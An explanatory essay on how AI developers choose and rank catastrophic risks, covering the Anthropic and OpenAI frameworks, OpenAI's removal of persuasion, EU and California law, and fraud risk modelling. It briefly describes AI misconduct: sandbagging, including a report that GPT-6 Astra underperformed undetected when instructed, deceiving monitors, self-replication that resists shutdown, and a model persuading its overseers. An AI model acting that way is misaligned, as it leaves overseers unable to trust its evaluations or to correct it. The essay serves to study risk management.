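# How AI developers and evaluators decide which catastrophic risks to address first

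## Why no developer can address every risk at once

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. These companies accept that such a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

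A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks cover a narrow set of risks, and even within that set developers practise triage, addressing some risks before others because they cannot address every risk at once.

An earlier review combined 74 lists of AI risks and sorted most of the 1,725 entries into 24 groups. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each group was to lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, their average estimate was above 5 percent for every group. These estimates are opinions, and some experts may have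 had the financial loss in mind rather than the deaths. Still, no group's average was low enough for a developer to dismiss it without giving a reason.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and drew on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level describes dangerous abilities, the security a company needs to store a model that has them, and the precautions it needs to let people use that model. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2 and described level 3 in detail. It left level 4 for later, but promised to define it before training any level-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures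 fell behind. The company called this approach "building the airplane while flying it", because it had to act on some parts of the policy before anyone could sensibly write the others.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI chose four risk categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every category was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if every category was rated high or below.

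Other companies joined after a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced a set of voluntary promises. The UK government published these *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024. The Computer Weekly article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the 16 signatories undertook to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. But each company sets its own thresholds, and it has none for a risk it has never listed. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had published a framework, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

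### The basic terms

Suppose a family buys an old house and has £10,000 for repairs. A surveyor finds worn wiring, a leaking gutter and a crack in one wall. New cable, a smoke alarm and a builder's visit are all safeguards, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe.

A threat model describes how harm could happen, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and the result. A threat model for a house fire might be that a cable overheats behind the plaster, the insulation catches fire at night, and the family wakes too late. An AI developer's might be that someone with a little laboratory training asks a model for help, the model fills the gaps in their knowledge, and they make and release a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that analysts work in both directions, starting from a disaster to ask how AI might contribute, and starting from a model's ability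 to ask where it might lead. Some threat models involve no malicious person. One example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up across all outcomes. If a house's wiring has a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that costs £200,000 and a 10 percent chance of a blown circuit that costs £300, its expected harm is £2,000 plus £30, or £2,030 a year. A gutter with a 50 percent chance of doing £1,000 of damage this winter has an expected harm of £500. The wiring ranks higher, although the gutter is far more likely to cause damage.

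The family may also agree to call an engineer once the crack is wider than five millimetres. Similarly, a capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, calls for stated safeguards. The width of the crack is only a sign of danger, chosen because a ruler can measure it. A risk threshold limits the danger itself by setting the probability and severity of harm that a developer will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a strict example from aviation, the US regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. When the paper was written, no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of that kind.

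Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, such as the small chance of fire in a rewired house. Marginal risk is the risk that one more thing adds to a stated baseline. An electric heater adds little fire risk to a house with sound wiring but much more to one with faulty wiring, so marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline so that no company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

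A risk report is a periodic account of a developer's models and their abilities, the threat models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. A neglected tail is a possible outcome of extreme severity that few safeguards, tests or commitments address.

### What is in short supply

A developer with billions of dollars runs short of other resources before money, beginning with specialists. In 2023 Anthropic worked on biological weapons first, with outside biosecurity experts, and expected to bring in specialists on cyberattacks and on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons later. OpenAI divided risks into categories partly so that experts could build the tests for their own field, and it wanted to keep the set of categories small.

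Every addition to the list also takes evaluators' time and computing power. OpenAI planned to test for the worst case it knew of by running each evaluation on versions of the model with specially written prompts and on versions fine-tuned (given further training) for the misuse in question, both with and without safeguards. Under Anthropic's rule, a model counted as level 3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. To rule this out for a model that cost $100 million to train, testers have to make an attempt comparable to what an attacker could do with just under $1 million.

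Much of this testing needs the finished model, so it delays the release of a product the company wants to sell. Campos and colleagues suggest using the time before the final training run to develop threat models, set thresholds, and predict which safeguards the model will need. Two tasks would remain for the weeks before release, measuring the model itself and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of things to look for. This would shorten the delay, but if testing turned up a surprise in the last week, the company would still have to choose between releasing late and responding in a hurry.

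Safeguards also make models less useful. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills, which speed up drug discovery but could also make it easier to build a weapon. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous question about viruses will also block some people who work on vaccines. OpenAI gave this as a reason for separate risk categories, because a safeguard that fits one field makes "broader, more disruptive actions" less necessary. A developer may therefore leave a risk partly unaddressed even when it has a safeguard available, because the safeguard would restrict legitimate users too much.

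### Three ways a framework can be incomplete

Some harms are missing from developers' lists because nobody has thought of them. OpenAI described its own list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to look for what it called unknown unknowns. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* also describes its public contest, in which each of the ten best submissions on unusual but plausible dangers would win $25,000 in credits for using its models. Campos and colleagues give an example of what such a search can find. Analysts had assumed that a model would help with biological weapons through knowledge it absorbed in training. Then models became able to take in very long documents, so a user could supply the missing knowledge in the request.

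In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the company's then head of Preparedness argued that clever people thinking in a room will never find some dangers, so a developer has to release models carefully and watch how the public uses them. This argument is sensible for harms that begin small, but much weaker for the harms that frameworks exist to prevent, which the Frontier Model Forum says could be instantaneous or irreversible and often come without adequate warning.

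Other harms are well known, but nobody can measure them reliably. Nuclear engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the past failure rates of its parts. AI developers have few such records, and for loss of control they have no historical precedent. Measurement is unsettled even for more familiar threats. The usual approach is to look for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Yet NIST, the US government's standards agency, was still asking for public comment on its draft about how to evaluate uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), as late as 24 November 2026. NIST also states in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, so a developer who assumes either one is deciding without evidence.

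A third group consists of harms that a developer can describe and test for but cannot adequately prevent, such as theft of a model. Under Anthropic's security standard for level 3, criminals and other non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal a model, and states had to be unable to do so "without significant expense". This left the risk of theft by a state willing to pay. Campos and colleagues write that few mitigations exist for the most consequential risks, so a developer can mainly vary how capable a model it builds. Anthropic conceded that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs.

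These gaps need different kinds of work. More safeguards don't help with a harm that nobody has identified, and a better test for model theft doesn't improve the security that prevents it. A risk can also move from one group to another, as the risk involving long documents did once somebody noticed it.

### What general risk management advises

Organisations outside AI have long faced this problem, and the standard advice does not require them to remove every risk. NIST warns that trying to do so can be counterproductive, because unrealistic expectations lead organisations to waste scarce resources. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and recommends giving the highest risks the most urgent and thorough attention. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter of NIST's voluntary framework that sets out specific steps, says organisations should prioritise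 their treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". They should start measuring with the most significant risks and document the ones they will not or cannot measure.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) gives similar advice in ISO 31000, its general risk management standard. It asks organisations to analyse likelihood and consequences, compare the results with criteria they set beforehand, and write a treatment plan that states the order of work. ISO also notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques to analyse such events.

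In the 2018 text of ISO 31000, ISO tells organisations to balance the benefits of a treatment against its cost, effort and disadvantages, and to look beyond purely economic considerations. Saeri and colleagues read this standard as advice to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, but the text does not go that far. In the old house, the wiring carries about four times the expected harm of the gutter, but that doesn't mean it should get four times the money. A £30 smoke alarm might remove much of the danger, and a risk that no repair can reduce should get no repair money, however large it is.

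This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI for two reasons. First, a developer has to know roughly which risks are most significant to start with them, and the evidence NIST suggests includes past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such reports, so it is easy to rank too low. Second, some risks have no good safeguard. ISO says to record these risks and keep them under review, and it allows an organisation to retain a risk by informed decision. NIST is stricter and says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. However, a developer that cannot measure a risk can argue that nobody has shown it to be present.

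### Five decisions

A developer that cannot address every risk at once has to make five decisions. It decides which risks to list, since only listed risks get tests and safeguards. It ranks those risks, perhaps by the route to harm or by expected harm. It chooses what will trigger action, such as a test score above which a model needs stronger protection. It divides money, staff and computing power among the possible safeguards. Finally, it decides when to revise the ranking.

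Textbook risk management has nearly the same steps. Campos and colleagues cite a review of practice across industries that found five: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. An organisation following these steps allocates resources during planning, before it has identified or analysed any risks. This suits an airline, which knows from long experience roughly where its dangers lie. An AI developer that fixes its budget this early is guessing, and later rankings can repeat the guess because they will be based on evidence about the risks that already have a team and a set of tests.

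Revision is therefore a substantive part of managing these risks. NIST expects organisations to have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks, and to keep tracking risks for which no measure yet exists. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Developers have often changed their frameworks. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in October 2024, and the later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, down from four in the first.

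## How a risk gets onto a developer's list

A developer's first step in setting priorities is choosing which risks to list, and it is the hardest step for outsiders to see. A company that tests a model for a listed danger has a result to publish, and a bad result may delay a release. Nobody runs the test for a danger the company left off, so no result can later show that leaving it off was a mistake.

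The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, gives the company's criteria for listing a risk. OpenAI still judged its models by the framework in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), although it had promised to revise it the month before in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### The five criteria

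OpenAI begins by asking whether a capability presents a real risk of severe harm. It draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. The capability belongs in the company's main list, the Tracked Categories, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- The risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible.
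- It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- It is severe if "a plausible threat model within the capability area" leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It is net new if the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. An old kind of attack can still count as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less skilled attacker.
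- It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm at once, or if nobody can prevent it after that point because there are no "feasible measures" to repair it.

Biological weapons meet all five criteria. A model could plausibly cause harm by guiding a beginner through the laboratory work. OpenAI can measure progress toward that ability with questions on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release. An outbreak could kill thousands. The tools of 2021 did not give beginners this kind of help, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

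Four of the criteria describe the danger itself. Measurability also depends on how good the available tests are, and they may be much worse for a severe danger than for a mild one.

### Tracked and Research Categories

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these capabilities each time it releases a model that the framework covers. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it.

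A second list, the Research Categories, holds capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It has five entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which is doing worse in a test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, make copies of itself and resist shutdown
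- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It lists only "potential" responses, and it promises periodic reviews but sets no deadline for moving a capability up to the main list. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only Tracked Categories. Research Categories therefore get much less public scrutiny.

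Several risks lost their place on the main list in April 2025. Persuasion left the framework entirely, while nuclear and radiological risk, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. OpenAI did not name the criterion that any of them failed, but its definitions and stated reasons suggest answers for three of them:

| Criterion | Persuasion | Nuclear and radiological | Autonomous replication |
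|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Disputed | Doubtful, given the physical barriers | Doubtful to OpenAI, which calls the threat models immature |
| Measurable | Difficult before release | Not fully, outside classified research | Partly |
| Severe | Apparently not, in OpenAI's view | Yes for nuclear, less clear for radiological | Yes, by definition |
| Net new | Arguably, in scale and cost | Yes, if AI enabled a group that could not otherwise build a weapon | Yes |
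| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | Yes for a nuclear explosion | Probably, since the system would resist shutdown |

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework placed a model at the highest level for persuasion if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the new framework, OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people.

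OpenAI explained that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This wording suggests that OpenAI left persuasion out because its harms were not severe enough. For example, a propaganda campaign that swings an election could do a country lasting damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

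thezvi concluded that the only criterion that could exclude persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot changes minds. For example, a team from Cornell and MIT found that conversations with one led people to question conspiracy theories. But it is much harder to tell from such a result whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

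Neither of these reasons fully explains the decision. OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria, so a risk that is slow to develop or hard to test can still be included there. Persuasion is on neither list. Either OpenAI saw too little potential for severe harm from it, or OpenAI had another reason it did not give.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to other policies: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its support for an industry standard and state laws on content provenance, which help people trace where an image or recording came from.

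thezvi accepts part of this reasoning. If people can deal with a harm after it starts, he agrees that this is a good reason to leave it out. His objection is that persuasion may remove the will to deal with it, because the people who would have to act "would be persuaded not to". An extremely persuasive model could even convince its users that it is not persuasive. He doubts that laws or public education could protect people from a model like that, even if society prepared in advance.

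This argument assumes a model with the persuasive power that OpenAI put at the top of its old scale, and thezvi himself rated a late-2023 OpenAI model as low. But the framework is meant to prepare for capabilities before they arrive, so their absence today is a weak reason to stop measuring them. OpenAI's alternative, monitoring after release, is better suited to ordinary propaganda, where investigators can find and close the accounts involved, than to a model that could persuade the investigators themselves.

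Some specialists thought it was reasonable to drop persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the decision "seems right", though it expresses some worry about manipulation and deception. The framework still covers parts of both dangers. Its category for undermining safeguards includes deception, and its category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving access or information. The main thing it leaves out is persuasion of the public.

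Goldman and Kahn quoted critics who were concerned about that gap. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them. Neither criticism shows that persuasion meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but companies could help address Bogen's concern by publishing the latest test results for any risk category they remove.

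### Nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves

OpenAI gave fuller reasons for moving nuclear and radiological risk. Some basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working bomb takes extensive, classified expertise. It also takes fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), special equipment and knowledge of ballistics. These obstacles make a decisive role for a chatbot less plausible. OpenAI added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard to measure.

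Severity cannot explain OpenAI's change on nuclear risks. OpenAI expects these risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, such as a device that scatters radioactive material, so it gives research on them priority. It also continues to train its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it tests whether they do. thezvi, who opposed most of the other changes, could "live with" this one because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats.

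The case for moving autonomous replication is weaker. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, because that ability met the critical level. In 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. It kept self-improvement on the main list as a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

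Autonomous replication seems to meet several of the criteria easily. OpenAI's definition requires the system's illegal activities to add up to severe harm. No tool available in 2021 could do this, and a system that copies itself and resists shutdown would be very hard to stop. Doubts remain about the route to harm and the tests. thezvi disputed both doubts, citing a report from the same week on RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication. He read the report as showing that models were already close to this ability.

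The definition may partly explain why the threat model looks immature. OpenAI counts only replication that causes severe harm without using a capability from a Tracked Category. But hacking, which OpenAI tracks under cybersecurity, would obviously help a system spread. Excluding the routes that involve hacking or biological weapons leaves analysts with fewer and stranger ones to describe. The division avoids counting the same danger twice, but it also makes replication look less threatening than it would if analysts considered it as a whole.

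### When no good test exists

Developers have sensible reasons to require that a risk be measurable. A capability threshold is useless without a test that shows when a model has reached it. Without a test, a team also can't tell whether it needs a safeguard or whether the safeguard worked. When specialists are scarce, a company gets more from their time if their results can change a decision.

However, a good test may be missing for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. Secrecy laws keep bomb designs from the people who would write the test questions, as well as from terrorists. A new kind of threat may lack a test because nobody has had time to build one. In both cases, the criterion can keep a severe risk off the main list because people know so little about it.

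Measurement may also become harder as models improve. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model was able to do so undetected. This shows that a low score from a very capable model can be misleading, but not that Astra underperforms unprompted, because OpenAI had pushed it to evade its monitors. If a new danger came mainly from models like this, it might fail the measurability criterion because the models were so capable.

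Once a risk is on OpenAI's list, weak evidence can lead to stronger precautions, whereas for an unlisted risk it is a reason to wait. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes cases in which the company treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It would be more consistent to list every plausible and severe risk and use measurability to decide what work each one needs. Risks with good tests would get thresholds, and the others would get research on tests and some precautions in the meantime. The Research Categories come close to this, but OpenAI has made few firm commitments about them.

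thezvi goes further and rejects the idea of defending only against dangers that a company can describe in detail. He regretted that OpenAI had also dropped "unknown unknowns", which the 2023 framework treated as a category of their own. The commentator in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed that deletion, on the grounds that the category "never made sense" and OpenAI had ignored it. Both positions have some merit. A developer can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't imagined, but it can set aside staff to look for new ones, and it can do that without giving them a category.

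### How other developers choose

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed how its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, decide which risks belong in a framework. It found four features that justify inclusion. The model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. The harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be one that could be instant or irreversible.

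These features closely resemble OpenAI's criteria, which OpenAI says it based partly on Meta's framework. The main difference is that the Forum does not consider whether the risk can be measured. It says that a credible path may be unlikely, and that the catastrophic potential of some risks justifies including low-probability scenarios. Its example of large economic damage, tens of billions of dollars, is also lower than OpenAI's. That figure is close to the one in the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage.

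Developers usually begin with a preliminary investigation and conversations with experts. If a danger looks serious, they examine it through forecasts, surveys, workshops, the history of similar technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might unfold. They do this to turn a broad fear into a specific scenario. For example, "AI and chemical weapons" might become a case in which someone with little skill uses a model to make a known chemical agent. Analysts can then list the tasks that person would need help with, and evaluators can test a model on each one.

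By June 2025, the Forum saw consensus forming around three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third area includes systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas. Persuasion was not one of them, although Google DeepMind has since set a threshold for harmful manipulation.

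This agreement is only modest evidence that the companies chose the right risks. They read one another's frameworks, consult many of the same experts and borrow one another's criteria, so they could easily all miss the same risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that governments in many countries already recognise the dangers in these frameworks, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. That makes it easier to agree about biological attacks than about political manipulation, since people disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. Easy agreement helps the industry settle on a shared list, but it has little to do with how much harm a risk could cause.

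### How the law changes the list

Until recently, a developer could add or remove a risk without considering any law on frontier AI. OpenAI now has to take account of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both. The new document does not replace the earlier *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

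The legal list starts from a much lower level of harm than OpenAI's own framework. For its duties under the two regimes, OpenAI includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its own framework describes thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would therefore count under the legal definition but fall far short of OpenAI's own. Slow and structural harms are still hard to include under the legal definition, because they build up over many small events rather than in a single incident.

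OpenAI's document covers the four systemic risks that the EU code names: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. Such a campaign might not kill anyone or destroy any property, so it would not qualify for the list based on deaths and damage alone. Manipulation is on this list because the EU code names it, and OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* still leaves persuasion out.

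For a time, it was unclear whether the code would include manipulation. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were worried that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework the same month. About a year later, the company again included manipulation in a framework, this one written to satisfy regulators.

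Other risks that OpenAI had moved off its main list also returned, at least in part. CBRN includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Loss of control covers a model that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's example for the highest of the three loss-of-control levels is a system that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it, which is very close to autonomous replication.

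These risks are on the legal list but do not yet get the same treatment as the older ones. OpenAI sets three capability levels each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, as it did when it dropped persuasion. The upper two CBRN levels describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons why it can't fully study nuclear weapons. The levels for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

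The law has had a clearer effect on how OpenAI can change the list. OpenAI commits to reviewing the new framework at least every 12 months and to presenting material changes to a committee of its board. It must then publish each material change, with a justification, within 30 days. To remove manipulation again, the company would have to explain why publicly and still satisfy the regulators for whom it wrote the document.

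## Ranking risks by how the harm would happen

An entry such as "cybersecurity" on a developer's list of risks covers thousands of possible attacks, from a stolen password to a national blackout. No team can test for all of them, so developers also need to prioritize within each entry. One way is to compare threat models and work first on the routes to harm that look most dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks that developers had published by late 2025. Anthropic described mapping actors, attack pathways and harms, and Google DeepMind described analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Neither company's framework included the scenarios themselves, and OpenAI's didn't either. Developers have good reasons to keep routes to a weapon private, but outsiders can't check the rankings without them. Online fraud is a better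 example because a government team has published its method and results.

### Following a fraud from start to finish

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a good scenario includes the source of the threat, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop it, and the final harm. Analysts can build a ranking from such scenarios in five steps.

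The same help from an AI model makes more difference to some criminals than to others. A group that already employs a forger, for example, gains little from a model that can write a false letter. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute studied romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which a criminal poses as a chief executive to make an employee send money. They chose these crimes with advice from law enforcement. For each crime, they described three kinds of criminal: a person with few technical skills, a person who can program, and an organised group with specialists.

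Mai and colleagues divided each fraud into six stages. In a romance scam, the criminal makes a plan, learns about possible victims, creates a false identity, wins a victim's trust and asks for money, avoids detection, and repeats the scam on more people.

**Evaluators can look for the step that stops most attempts.** Suppose 80 percent of attempted scams get as far as a convincing profile, 5 percent of those win a victim's trust, and half of those get the money past the victim's bank. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed. A model that made every profile convincing would raise the total to only 25, while a model that doubled the share of convincing profiles that win a victim's trust would raise it to 40. Even if a model's help with profiles looks impressive in a test, it matters little because most attempts already get past that step.

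In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this step a bottleneck. They looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks by studying the timelines of past breaches and asking experts what resources an attacker needs for each stage. They found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and often missed stages where AI showed significant potential, such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection.

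To judge how much a model eases that step, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how much it reduces the time and skill required, how often it succeeds, and whether it can repeat the work on many targets. The last measure matters even if no single attempt becomes more likely to work, because a scammer who can hold fifty conversations at once will still find more victims.

Mai and colleagues compared models' answers with what a criminal could typically find by searching the web. They ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models and graded the answers from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them. About 88.5 percent got a 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6 percent got a 4 or more, the level at which material is ready to use. For models retrained to remove their safeguards, that share was 22.5 percent.

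In tests by Mai and colleagues, the choice of model affected the grades far more than the type of fraud did, and the type of criminal hardly mattered. A ranking should therefore account for the model used, and place a fraud that uses a model without safeguards above the same fraud with a protected model. The ranking also needs regular updates because AI agents have improved since the tests. The top grades required a model to carry out tasks largely by itself, which Mai and colleagues considered beyond the models of the time. They also tested only text, which leaves out cloned voices.

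To choose which cyberattacks to study, Rodriguez and colleagues considered how common each type is, how much damage it does, and how much AI could help. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack patterns. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also favours scenarios that have been common in the past, where data exist. This is sensible for fraud, since romance scams alone cost people in the UK £106 million a year. For catastrophes without precedent, developers need to give more weight to severity and AI's likely contribution.

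### Steps that several routes share

A ranked list can hide steps that different routes to harm share. Engineers show these overlaps with a fault tree, which Bell Labs introduced in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, as Ruijters and Stoelinga explain in *Fault Tree Analysis*. The unwanted event goes at the top, and its possible causes branch below it. Causes joined by an OR gate can each produce the event alone, while causes joined by an AND gate must all occur.

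Suppose the top event is a company paying a fraudster. An OR gate below it joins three routes: a forged email from the chief executive, a phone call in a cloned voice, and a message from a supplier's hijacked account. Each route has an AND gate, because the trick must fool an employee and the bank must release the payment.

Suppose that in one year the email route would cause 40 thefts and the other two routes 30 each. Training that stops half of the email frauds prevents 20 thefts. A bank check that stops half of all fraudulent payments prevents 50, and one that stops only a quarter prevents 25, so a weaker safeguard on the shared step can prevent more thefts than a stronger one on a single route. The bank check's advantage may be larger in practice, because criminals who fail by email can switch to the telephone but still need to get a payment through the bank. However, a criminal who learns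 to defeat the bank's check can defeat it on every route.

Fault trees also help analysts decide where to start. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be enough if any one event were removed. In this example, a successful forged email and a released payment form one such set. Touzet and colleagues recommend giving these sets priority because they show where a system is most vulnerable. If a set contains only one event, that event alone is enough to cause the harm.

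Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when events depend on each other. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous request in a hundred gets past both. But if both filters miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and the second filter adds nothing. This could easily happen if a developer builds both filters from the same model.

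*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current risk models treat such abilities as independent, so they can underestimate how often an attacker will complete every step of an attack.

Fault trees also came from the study of machines, whose parts don't learn from failure the way criminals do. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses what went wrong in 100 failed phishing attempts to design the next one. Analysts therefore have to redraw a fault tree for a deliberate attack as attackers and defenders change their methods.

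### The faults of the risk matrix

Analysts can use a fault tree to compare routes to the same harm. To compare different harms, such as a blackout and an epidemic, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They place each risk in a cell, whose colour or rating gives the risk's priority. The British government uses a matrix in its National Risk Register, and the software vendor Validaitor lists matrices among the formats developers can use for risk estimates under the EU's code.

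Risk matrices are popular because they are simple and need very little data. But in 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that they can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that a growing number of scientists, engineers and managers have taken up his criticism.

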